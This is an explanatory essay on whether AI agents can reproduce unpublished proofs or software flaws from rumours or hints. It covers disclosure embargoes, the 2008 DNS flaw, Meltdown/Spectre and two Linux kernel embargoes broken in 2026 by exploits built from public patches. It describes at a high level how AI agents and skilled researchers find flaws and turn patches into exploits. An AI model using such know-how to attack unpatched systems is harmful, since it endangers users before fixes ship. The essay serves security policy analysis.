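# Can AI agents reproduce an unpublished proof or software vulnerability once they know it exists?

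## The claim and the terms it uses

In 2026 AI agents became able to find serious flaws in widely used software and to prove conjectures that had been open for decades. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal, alone or in a team. Whoever finds a software flaw usually keeps it secret until the programmers have fixed it, and mathematicians usually keep a proof secret until they have checked it and written it up. News that a finding exists tends to get out before the details do. The question is whether someone who has heard only that news can use agents to reproduce the finding.

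On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and disclosed that it had begun the search after hearing a rumour. That day, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalled a remark about software bugs from two weeks earlier and asked, "Is the same now true of mathematics?" He suggested that people who want to get there first might spend millions of dollars on language models simply because they know an unpublished solution exists.

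Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, made the remark in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). He had just repaired a flaw in an OCaml web library and had noticed that his own agents could work out how to exploit it from a rough idea of what it was about. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, repeated the remark on 10 September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). He wrote one sentence of his own, saying that a mere rumour of an exploit is enough for an agent to find it, and filled the rest of the post with quotations from Madhavapeddy and Willison. His endorsement gave the remark authority but added no evidence.

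The wording of the claim changed as people repeated it. In the original post, an agent needs "a broad direction to search in". A day later, on the social network Mastodon, Madhavapeddy (2026) went further and wrote that the fix now matters less than the knowledge that the bug exists. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, writes that "the slightest hint" can be enough. The summary at the top of *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, says "a bug description is sufficient", but the item further down says a rumour alone is enough. A rumour, a direction and a description provide very different amounts of information. Few people in the field would be surprised that an agent can find a bug from a description, but it would be a much bigger discovery if an agent could find one knowing only that it exists.

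### Vulnerabilities, embargoes and proofs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. Until users install the patch, anyone who knows of the vulnerability can attack them, so the people who handle vulnerabilities try to limit who knows about them.

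People who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the program, and publish it once a patch is ready or a deadline passes. The agreed period of silence before publication is called an embargo. A finder can also choose full disclosure and publish everything immediately. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that for years he told new team members that researchers who report in confidence are doing the project a favour, and that the project owes them a response and credit in return.

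A case from PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Drupal websites, shows how long an embargo can be. Willison (2026) reproduces the timetable that the finders, a research team at the security company Wiz, had intended. Wiz found the first vulnerability on 19 August 2026 with the help of AI models and reported to the PHP security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and began work on a fix. The patched releases and public disclosure were planned for 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported to the team. Work on the patch began 28 days into this embargo.

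When an embargo ends, the maintainers normally publish an advisory, a notice describing the vulnerability, and the vulnerability gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue. An embargo works only if there is no rediscovery before it ends. Rediscovery means that a second party finds the same vulnerability or result without receiving it from the first.

In mathematics, the secret is a proof or disproof of a conjecture, which is a statement that someone has proposed as true and nobody has yet settled. A few conjectures carry prize money. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Many recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John Cook (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had posted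 a Lean version on the same day as the ordinary text, and that producing proofs in this form was excruciatingly tedious until very recently.

Reliable automatic checking lets agents try thousands of ideas and discard the failures without a person reading any of them, which matters a good deal when the searcher has only a rumour to go on. Lean can check proofs this way. In software, a crash reveals some kinds of flaw, but by no means all. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that make a program break the implicit rules it should follow, usually without triggering the failures that automated tools detect. An "oracle" here is a test that gives a signal whenever a bug is present. Without such a test, a person or another system has to judge whether the agent's finding is real.

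### How much the searcher knows

Evidence about rumours is easier to judge when we know how much information the searcher started with. The table ranks these starting points from least information to most.

| What the searcher has | In software | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The program, and no particular reason to suspect it | The open conjecture and the published literature |
| An existence hint | News that somebody has found a vulnerability in the program | News that somebody has settled the conjecture |
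| A direction hint | The kind of flaw, or the part of the code | Whether the conjecture is true or false, or the type of method |
| A full description | An advisory that explains what the flaw is and where it lies | An outline of the main argument |
| The thing itself | The patch | The proof |

An existence hint is the knowledge that a result or vulnerability exists, with no information on how it works. A direction hint is information that narrows the search. Someone who has the full proof has nothing left to find, but someone who has the patch for a vulnerability can see which lines changed and still has to work out an exploit.

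Much of the evidence for the claim comes from the bottom two rows. Madhavapeddy cites an experiment in which an agent received the CVE description of each vulnerability it was to exploit. He also cites two attacks from 2026. The first attempt on the program marimo came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit, and the first attempt on the program Langflow came after 20 hours. The suspicious requests to his own server also arrived after he had made the patch public. These cases are good evidence that attackers, with or without agents, now turn a description or a patch into an attack within hours, but they are weak evidence about rumours, because in each case the attackers could read what the flaw was.

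Another of his figures can't be placed on the scale. Madhavapeddy gives the mean time to exploit, the average gap between the release of a patch and the first attack on the vulnerability, as minus seven days, meaning that the average attack came a week before the patch. The figure is from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on cyberattacks. Mandiant (2026), the security business that compiles the report, says its metrics are based on attacks that the company's consultants investigated in 2025. The data are therefore older than the models Madhavapeddy was using. An attacker who strikes before the patch may have found the vulnerability alone, bought it or heard about it from somebody, and the average doesn't distinguish these cases.

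### What a rumour can do for a searcher

A rumour that a proof or vulnerability exists may give someone a reason to pay for a search, and may also shorten that search. What people call a rumour may contain much more information than the fact that the proof or vulnerability exists.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the clearest example of why someone would commit resources to an attempt. According to the paper, rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, together with a "step change in performance" of a new internal model, inspired the company to try all the problems that remained open. A rumour that only motivates an attempt does not make the mathematics easier.

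Its effect on the decision can still be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. A prize is worth $1 million and an attempt at it costs $100,000. The chance that a solution is within reach, so that the attempt would find it, is 2%. The average return is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000, so the attempt loses $80,000 on average and a sensible investor declines. Then a rumour goes round that somebody has solved the problem. False rumours exist too, so the investor cannot take it as proof, but suppose that such a rumour is ten times likelier to arise if a solution is within reach than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds go up tenfold:

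- before the rumour, 2 to 98, which is a probability of 2%;
- after the rumour, 20 to 98, which is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%.

The average return is now about $170,000 and the attempt gains about $70,000. Nothing about the search has changed, including its price.

The attempt breaks even at a probability of 10%, so a rumour only about five and a half times likelier to circulate if true than if false would have been enough. This calculation ignores that if the rumour is true, somebody else already has the solution and may publish first, which reduces the prize's value to the investor. If the attempt cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, it would gain $10,000 on average at the original 2%, and the investor would go ahead without any rumour. As searches get cheaper, more people will attempt them without a rumour.

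Narrowing the search lowers its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has 50 modules, exactly one of which has a flaw, and that an agent can search a module thoroughly for $200. If the agent searches the modules in random order, the flawed one is equally likely to be anywhere from first to fiftieth, so the agent searches 25.5 modules on average, at a cost of $5,100. A hint that names the module reduces the cost to $200, and a hint that leaves five candidates reduces it to $600 on average.

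An existence hint does not change the $5,100 figure, but the searcher now knows there is something to find. This knowledge matters more when agents are unreliable, because a real agent can search the right module and miss the flaw. After 50 modules without success, someone with no information would probably give up, while someone who knows the flaw exists has a reason to search them again.

The information in real rumours is harder to quantify. Gossip about a proof tends to include names, which can suggest the method because mathematicians often publish for years on the approach they favour. It may also include what made the work possible. Willison took OpenAI to have heard that people had solved the problems with language models, which would suggest that other language models could do it too. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the two mathematicians whose work prompted the rumour, alleges that OpenAI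 concentrated on "forcing", an often neglected part of the Navier–Stokes problem, after learning what the pair were doing, according to Scientific American. If that is right, the rumour contained a direction hint. OpenAI, however, reports that it gave its agents every variant of the problem.

### Cheaper than the first time, or cheap enough for many

People who worry that agents can repeat a discovery cheaply may mean that the repeat costs less than the first discovery did, or that it costs so little that a great many people can afford it. If a company spends $5 million to repeat ten years of work by a large team, the repeat is cheap only in the first sense.

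Few can afford a search like OpenAI's. Its executives put the cost of the proof in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Companies bill for language models by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million worth, went on Navier–Stokes. These figures are rough because OpenAI used a different, unreleased model.

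Finding some software flaws takes little time, money or expertise. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. If a rumour of a bug leads to this kind of search, a very large number of people can act on it.

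Other searches fall in between. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in a search for weaknesses in cryptography, and that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that it solved. He adds that OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent $2,000 on without solving. If nine $2,000 attempts failed for each one that succeeded (an invented ratio), each solution would really cost $20,000. An existence hint is most useful in this situation, because it helps the searcher pick problems that can be solved.

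### The rival explanation

Agents capable enough to find a proof or vulnerability soon after a rumour about it might also have found it without any hint. In every case, therefore, the timing alone doesn't show that the rumour helped.

In March 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that a substantial amount of important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and telling it to find flaws. Willison quotes the prediction in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. Later results tend to support Ptacek. When Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest methods worked best. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, probably too many to be explained by a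 rumour about one bug. Willison quotes his estimate that about 75% of them contained something that needed attention.

For a large program, an existence hint may carry almost no information. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, report that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. An attacker who heard that month that SharePoint had a critical bug would have learned almost nothing. An agent sent to look for that bug might well have found a different one, which would not be rediscovery. News that someone has solved a famous problem in mathematics is much more informative because it is much more surprising. Even there, OpenAI gave two reasons for its search, and the new model might have reached the same proof if the company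 had tried it on the problem for the second reason alone.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Samuel Groß, 2026) examines how often separate searches of the same code find the same flaws. It compares two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. BigSleep uses a language model. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks this method is likely to underestimate the overlap, and dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. On these figures, it is common to rediscover a flaw without a rumour that it exists, but a large share of the flaws were within reach of only one tool. Two agents that run on similar language models might well overlap more than an agent and a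 fuzzer do.

People rediscovered one another's secrets long before AI agents existed. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalls an integral equation that came up in three unrelated military projects during the Second World War. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, getting the answer to all of them took the equivalent of three independent discoveries and caused a delay of six months to a year, or probably more. No rumour passed between the groups, which ran into the same equation because their problems required it.

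To measure directly how much a hint helps, one can run the search with and without it, keeping the agents, target and budget the same. If the agents succeeded 70% of the time with the hint and 60% without it (invented figures again), the hint would have added ten percentage points to the success rate. Outside experiments, hardly anyone runs the search without the hint, because a company that has just found a proof or a bug has little reason to pay to find it again. That leaves only indirect signs in the public cases, such as how much the rumour gave away, when the search began, how closely the second finding resembles the first, and whether similar agents had already searched the same target and missed it.

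## How people found bugs from hints before AI agents

People worked out secret vulnerabilities from hints long before they had AI agents. Two cases, from 2008 and 2018, are publicly documented well enough to show what information outsiders had and how long they took.

### The flaw in the internet's naming system, 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the name of a website into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a better way to stream video when he noticed a trick that would let attackers send people to false addresses. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky needed 20 seconds to explain the problem to Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie asked him never to repeat it over an insecure phone.

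The trick improved an old attack called cache poisoning. When a DNS server asks for an address, an attacker can send it a forged reply. The server accepts the forgery if it arrives before the real reply and carries the right identification number, one of about 65,000. If the forgery fails, the attacker normally has to wait, because the server stores the real answer and doesn't ask again until that answer expires, seconds to days later. Kaminsky had found a way to keep trying without waiting.

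No details of the DNS flaw are known to have leaked while only insiders knew it existed. Sid Faber's *Responsible Disclosure* (2008) gives the timeline. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, first heard of the flaw on 19 March. DNS specialists met at Microsoft on 31 March to agree on a repair, and CERT then contacted about 150 suppliers. The patches came out on 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting.

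Attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the specialists chose one that would hide the flaw. Their patch made an attacker guess a second number as well as the first. This makes any cache poisoning harder, so the patch revealed little about Kaminsky's version of the attack. On 8 July, Kaminsky held a press conference, asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, and promised to give the details on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

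Outsiders had a strong direction hint, much more than a rumour. The same day, US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, named the type of attack and the repair in an advisory. It also warned that new methods could reliably poison a domain of the attacker's choosing on most DNS software. A day later, Steven Bellovin (2008) pointed out in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that Vixie had described the basic idea at a conference in 1995. Robert McMillan (2008) reported in *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS* that Kaminsky nevertheless believed nobody could work out the attack from the advisory.

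Some experts doubted there was anything new to find. One was Thomas Ptacek, the researcher who in 2026 predicted that agents would do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. He thought the announcement rehashed a weakness known since the 1990s, and changed his mind only after Kaminsky explained the attack to him by telephone. David Dagon of Georgia Tech, whom Kaminsky had also briefed, told McMillan that the world's DNS suppliers would hardly have patched at the same time for no reason. Anyone could have inferred this without a briefing, because companies seldom coordinate a large repair unless the problem is serious.

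Pieter de Boer found Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw 51 hours after its announcement, although the public learned of this only on 6 August (Thomas Claburn, 2008, *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*). The flaw had escaped detection for around 25 years before the announcement (Jake Edge, 2008, *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*). This is good evidence that the hint helped, though earlier finders may have kept quiet. Bruce Schneier saw no reason to believe that Kaminsky had been the first to find it (*The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier on Security). We also can't tell from the 51 hours how much de Boer owed to the news that a flaw existed and how much to the advisory. In *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) conceded that the idea that nobody can reverse-engineer a bug was "officially discredited".

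The German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. In *DNS Speculation* (2008), he explains that he had been preparing for an exam, had done almost no work on network protocols, and had spent a few minutes every other evening with a beginner's text on DNS. He called his guess "almost certainly wrong" and asked readers to tell him why it would fail. He was wrong about some details but had the central idea, a way to get a fresh attempt whenever the attacker wants one. A reader's comment under TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Latest Kaminsky DNS Issue* (2008) describes one of the other theories going round, about a different kind of network message. Without testing these guesses, a reader would not have known which to believe.

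A few hours after Flake's post, Ptacek's employer, Matasano Security, published a confirmation on its blog, then took it down and apologised, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs*. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, explained that Ptacek had drafted the text for August and that a colleague seems to have posted it in error. By then feed readers had saved copies. natron (2008), who had a copy, judged Flake's ideas "close, but incomplete" in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* and wrote that Matasano had filled in the rest.

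Working exploit code appeared on 23 July, two days after the leak, and Faber had confirmation of attacks by 30 July. The people who wrote that code had a full description from a company that Kaminsky had briefed, so their speed is weak evidence about what an attacker could have done with the advisory alone, or with Flake's guess.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2018

Kaminsky had announced publicly that he was keeping the details of a bug secret, but outsiders inferred Meltdown and Spectre, two related flaws in computer processors, from the repair.

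Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. Jann Horn (2018), of Google's security team Project Zero, showed that a program can detect these traces by timing memory accesses, and so read memory it should not be able to read. Horn reported the problem to the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, after a 222-day embargo.

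Much of the repair had to go into Linux, whose developers work in public. The change separated the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the memory of ordinary programs. Jonathan Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* on 20 December that a change this fundamental would normally cause years of debate, especially as it slowed computers by an estimated 5%. Yet the developers had accepted the first pieces at a stage of the release cycle when they normally take only important fixes. Corbet concluded that it looked like a security patch being prepared against a deadline.

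On New Year's Day a blogger who usually took little interest in security spent a few hours on the mystery. The result, python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), reasons from public clues:

- The stated purpose of the change was to stop attackers from learning where the kernel keeps things in memory. Researchers break that protection regularly, so it could not explain the hurry.
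- Someone had removed comments from the code, and the main documentation file was missing.
- The repair switched itself on only when it detected an affected processor, as an older repair for a hardware bug did.
- Microsoft had begun to make the same change in Windows in November.
- Employees of Intel, Amazon and Google were on the mailing list, which suggested a danger to cloud computing.

The blogger correctly inferred from these clues that a very severe hardware flaw was under embargo, but guessed the wrong mechanism. The guess was Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory chips by disturbing neighbouring cells, while the real flaw was in speculative execution. In a few hours, the blogger, an amateur, had produced a strong existence hint and part of a direction hint, but had not found the vulnerability.

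The missing direction came out almost immediately, in a press report that readers were discussing by 2 January. The report, reproduced in MetaFilter's *Intel CPU design flaw forces Linux and Windows kernel redesign* (2018), drew on a public remark by an AMD engineer. It suggested that Intel's processors might run instructions speculatively without checking whether the program had permission. Google (2018) published on 3 January, six days early, saying that public reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks. Unlike the embargo on Kaminsky's flaw, which failed through an insider's mistake, this one failed because outsiders were getting close to the answer, although none had yet published a working attack.

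Researchers at Graz University of Technology had gone further in private. They had proposed the Linux change in October as a defence against a lesser problem, and grew suspicious when large companies put so much effort into it. One of them told the Taipei Times (2018) that Linux developers usually explain their changes, but some explanations were missing here. The researchers concluded that the companies must be hiding a much bigger attack, then found one and reported it to Intel. Intel told them that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months, according to a Wired article that John Gruber (2018) quotes.

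The hint does not explain all of these discoveries, because Horn had found the flaws in April 2017, half a year before the Linux change became public. Paul Kocher, another of the finders, called the cluster of discoveries "a crazy coincidence". cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), by a researcher who worked in the field, offers a less mysterious explanation. Processor researchers start from the same published work, which for Meltdown goes back to about 2005, so they see much the same open questions and pursue the same ideas. The Graz group had both the hint and this shared background, so there is no way to tell how long it would have needed without the hint.

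### How often two people find the same flaw

The rate at which people rediscover vulnerabilities without a hint is a baseline for judging what a hint adds. Two studies from 2017 estimated this rate and got very different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied data on more than 200 exploits from a private collection, covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits were for vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these vulnerabilities had since become public through somebody else's work. In a typical year this happened to about 5.7% of a collection, and a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

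For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris searched the public records of software projects for flaws that more than one party had reported. They gathered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that between 15% and 20% of vulnerabilities have at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

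The two studies count different things, so each result can be right for its own kind of flaw. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed every case in which a second finder also kept quiet. They studied flaws that professionals had chosen because they were useful for attacks, and these may be harder to find than average. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products whose makers invite reports and often pay for them, so many people search the same code with similar tools.

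The estimated risk of an embargo depends heavily on which rate is used. Wiz intended a 58-day embargo for its PHP vulnerabilities. Over that period, the RAND rate, spread evenly over the year, implies about a 1% chance that somebody else finds and publishes a given flaw, while the Android rate implies a nearly 14% chance that somebody else reports it.

Both studies predate capable agents, and neither measures what happens after a hint. Groß's comparison of Google's two bug-finding tools is newer and found an overlap of 25%, but it covers only one program. In spring 2026, Linux developers also began to receive duplicate reports during embargoes from people using AI tools.

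### Why embargoes mostly held

Flake supposed that if a person with some background in security needs *N* days to work out the flaw from public information, a bright criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter of that. A 30-day ban on speculation would then protect people for the full 30 days only if *N* is more than 120. Without public speculation nobody learns *N*, so Flake thought the ban gave people "a warm and fuzzy feeling" and no extra time. The factor of four was his own assumption, but de Boer's 51 hours suggest that he was right to worry.

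The record of attacks is more favorable to Kaminsky. The first confirmed attack that Faber found came 22 days after the announcement and nine days after Matasano's leak, though there may have been earlier ones, since victims seldom report such attacks. As people patched, the vulnerable share of the home users' computers that Faber measured fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. DNS servers, measured separately, started at 62% and improved more slowly. Of the servers that people tested on Kaminsky's site, 85% were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July and just over half on 25 July, according to Claburn. Faber concluded that 30 days would have been enough time to patch, and that the early disclosure had let attacks begin before patching was complete.

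Keeping the details secret was useful even though an outsider could work them out in two days, because few people could do what de Boer did and de Boer did not publish. The risk would be much greater if more people could do it. In an example with invented numbers, 200 people try to work out a flaw from a hint, each with a 1% chance of succeeding before the embargo ends, and one in ten of those who succeed would misuse it. On average two people succeed, and the chance that at least one of them misuses the flaw is about 18%. If 20,000 people try with the same chance of success, about 200 succeed and about 20 misuse it.

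## Linux embargoes broken in spring 2026

In May 2026, two embargoes on serious Linux kernel flaws ended within four hours of starting. The researcher who wrote the exploits had worked from public patches, and there is no evidence that he used AI, though some commentators blamed AI and said embargoes no longer work. The better evidence about AI from that spring is that several people at a time were reporting the same bug to the kernel's developers.

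### Dirty Frag

Linux reaches most users through distributions, packaged versions such as Debian and Ubuntu. After the kernel's developers fix a flaw, each distribution still has to build and ship the fixed version. People who find serious flaws can therefore warn the distributions in advance on a private mailing list, linux-distros, which allows an embargo of up to 14 days. When the embargo ends, the finder posts the details to a public list, oss-security. Openwall, which hosts both lists, keeps a log of the times.

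In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of nearly any Linux system dating back to 2017. The team had found it with a one-hour AI scan, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, saw that the fix did not go far enough. On 29 and 30 April he privately reported two more flaws, which became known together as Dirty Frag, to the kernel's maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

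Kim also sent patches to netdev, the public mailing list for Linux networking. Kernel developers often fix security bugs in public without mentioning that they are dangerous. Kim and the maintainers withheld his exploit, his explanation and the fact that the changes repaired a serious vulnerability. Outsiders could therefore see the patch but had no hint that a vulnerability existed, the opposite of someone who has only heard a rumour of one.

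On 5 May, the maintainer Steffen Klassert added the fix for one of the flaws to the public networking code, according to a commenter in a thread where john_strinlai quotes Kim's timeline. Brad Spengler, who often points out unlabelled security fixes in the kernel, posted about this one on Twitter. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) explains that he read the change, recognised the flaw it fixed, built an exploit and published it on 7 May. He had no contact with anyone under the embargo, had not seen Kim's write-up and did not know that Kim planned to publish on 12 May.

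Kim had written to linux-distros at 15:01 UTC on 7 May to start a five-day embargo. He and the distributions had agreed that he would publish everything if a third party published first. His details were on the public list at 18:59, just under four hours later. SiCk's exploit used only one of the flaws, but the agreement led Kim to publish both, including one that the kernel's developers had not yet patched. No distribution had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

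How much Spengler revealed matters because each kernel release contains thousands of changes, and finding the right one is a large part of the work. SiCk recalls that Spengler called the change "copyfail-class", which identifies the kind of flaw. But jericho writes in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that Spengler posted a link without context, which from him typically means a security fix. Even a bare link would have told SiCk which change to read, and he already had a worked example of a related flaw in Copy Fail, which was about a week old by then.

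Nobody has shown that AI helped to break this embargo. SiCk does not mention AI, and he describes his work as standard practice once a security fix is public. The Decoder reported that third parties had discovered the flaw independently, but SiCk's first-hand account contradicts this for his exploit. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked him for correcting the record and said the case "tells us a lot" about how quickly people now get from fixes to exploits. SiCk took about two days from a public patch. AI may well be one reason for this speed, but in 2008 Pieter de Boer worked out Kaminsky's DNS flaw in only 51 hours, without AI and with much less information.

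### The flaw that Qualys found

A week later the same thing happened to the security company Qualys. It had found a flaw that had been in Linux since November 2016 and also gave ordinary users full control. According to Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), the company reported the flaw privately on 11 May, and the kernel's developers published a patch on 14 May. Qualys wrote to linux-distros at 22:58 UTC that evening, planning to publish on 20 May. By 02:21 the next morning it had posted a notice on the public list, after an embargo of less than three and a half hours.

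Spengler again published a short analysis of the patch, and SiCk again wrote exploits, two of them, on the day the patch came out. Qualys explains in *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) that the people who run the private list told it to go public because the exploits were already out. Qualys posted only a brief notice and held back its full advisory until 20 May so that distributions could finish their fixes. It says somebody derived an exploit from the public patch, but it does not mention AI in connection with either its own discovery or the exploit, so the use of AI is again only a suspicion.

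A reader of Spengler's post pointed out that Jann Horn, the Google researcher who had reported Meltdown and Spectre, had proposed a patch for the same problem in October 2020. The proposal had been on a public mailing list for five and a half years, yet Qualys still called the attack technique novel in 2026. After the developers accepted a patch and Spengler explained it, the exploits took less than a day. The contrast suggests that a clue can be public for years and go unnoticed until someone points out that it matters. It doesn't show how much pointing this out helped, because exploit writers had better tools in 2026 and Spengler's analysis contained more than the news that a flaw existed.

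The two broken embargoes are also less independent than they look, because Spengler chose the patch and SiCk wrote the exploit both times. They are good evidence of what two very skilled people can do, but weak evidence of how many others could do it.

Most embargoes on the linux-distros list held. From January to October 2026, the list handled 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The twelve kernel flaws reported there after the one from Qualys all stayed off the public list for at least two days, and most stayed off it until about the planned date. Openwall's log would probably include someone who published an exploit early, as SiCk did, but it would not include an attacker who found one of these flaws and kept quiet.

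### Is a bug found with AI already public?

The argument on oss-security about AI began nine days before Dirty Frag's embargo broke. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching for vulnerabilities with language models. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any bug found with a model, and to stop handling such bugs under embargo.

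Stanley worried, among other things, that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a model might reveal an embargoed bug to another user. Dahlman (2026) replied in the same thread that training a large model takes far longer than the list's 14-day embargo limit. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and the projects he works on allow embargoes of at most 90 days. On these figures, the embargo would usually end before a model could reveal the bug, but Stanley did not trust every company to stay that slow.

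Rediscovery is a more immediate danger. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, and that criminals can use the same models as honest researchers. Maintainers can't know who else has asked, so they should treat a bug found with a model as already public. In May Bachmeyer added that developers working under embargo can take longer to produce a patch. If attackers already know about the bug, that delay could leave users exposed for longer.

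The best reply came from some of Stanley's colleagues, and he included it in his summary on 29 April. They argued that public models are slow and expensive, so one person finding a bug with a model does not mean that the next person can do so trivially. To say otherwise is like saying that somebody with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. That is equally true of bugs people find by hand, so it can't be a reason to give up embargoes only for bugs found with AI.

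Greg Dahlman asked whether someone had found the vulnerability by running the code through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small free model, on a Mac Mini, or whether Anthropic had found it by spending tens of thousands of dollars on tokens. Anyone with a decent desktop computer can repeat the first kind of search, while few people will pay for the second. This distinction seems right to me, but it is hard to apply because a report need not reveal what the search cost or how many attempts failed.

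Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a discussion among kernel developers, wrote from his own experience of finding bugs with AI that the user's interaction with the tool matters a lot and luck matters even more. Luck can make a bug hard for any one person to find, but it protects an embargo only while few people are looking. Suppose a model finds a certain bug in one run out of 100. If ten other people each run it once, the chance that at least one of them finds the bug is about 10%. If 500 people do, the chance is over 99%.

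Maintainers may have reason to delay publishing a bug even if it is certain to come out. Dahlman pointed out that dropping an embargo does not produce a patch, and that models had sped up the reporting of flaws much more than their repair. A participant posting as ROI AI objected that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. Stanley wanted reports in public because his projects had so many private ones that accidents were breaking embargoes anyway, and because more people could then help with repairs. The disagreement is largely about whether secrecy delays attackers longer than it delays the patch, and nobody on the list had measured either delay. Stanley decided to keep advising colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary.

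### Duplicate reports and the kernel's new rule

People who handle vulnerability reports soon gave evidence for Bachmeyer's position. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, told the list on 29 April that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security reports, wrote on 6 May that duplicate reports had increased sharply, with up to three reports of one issue within two days.

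The same thing was happening outside Linux. In April the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder also cites a staff member who sorted such reports and noticed that after someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, a wave of nearly identical reports follows within days.

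None of these people says what share of all AI finds somebody else duplicated. The worst case Tarreau mentions is three reports in two days, and people remember an eleventh report better than a bug that only one person reported. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to a large project and heard of no duplicates, though Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer AI-written reports. Duplicates also happened before 2026. For example, jericho lists six finders of one Windows flaw from 2009. But the 2026 duplicates came strikingly close together, sometimes within a day or two, whereas the 2017 study of Android flaws looked for second finders over months.

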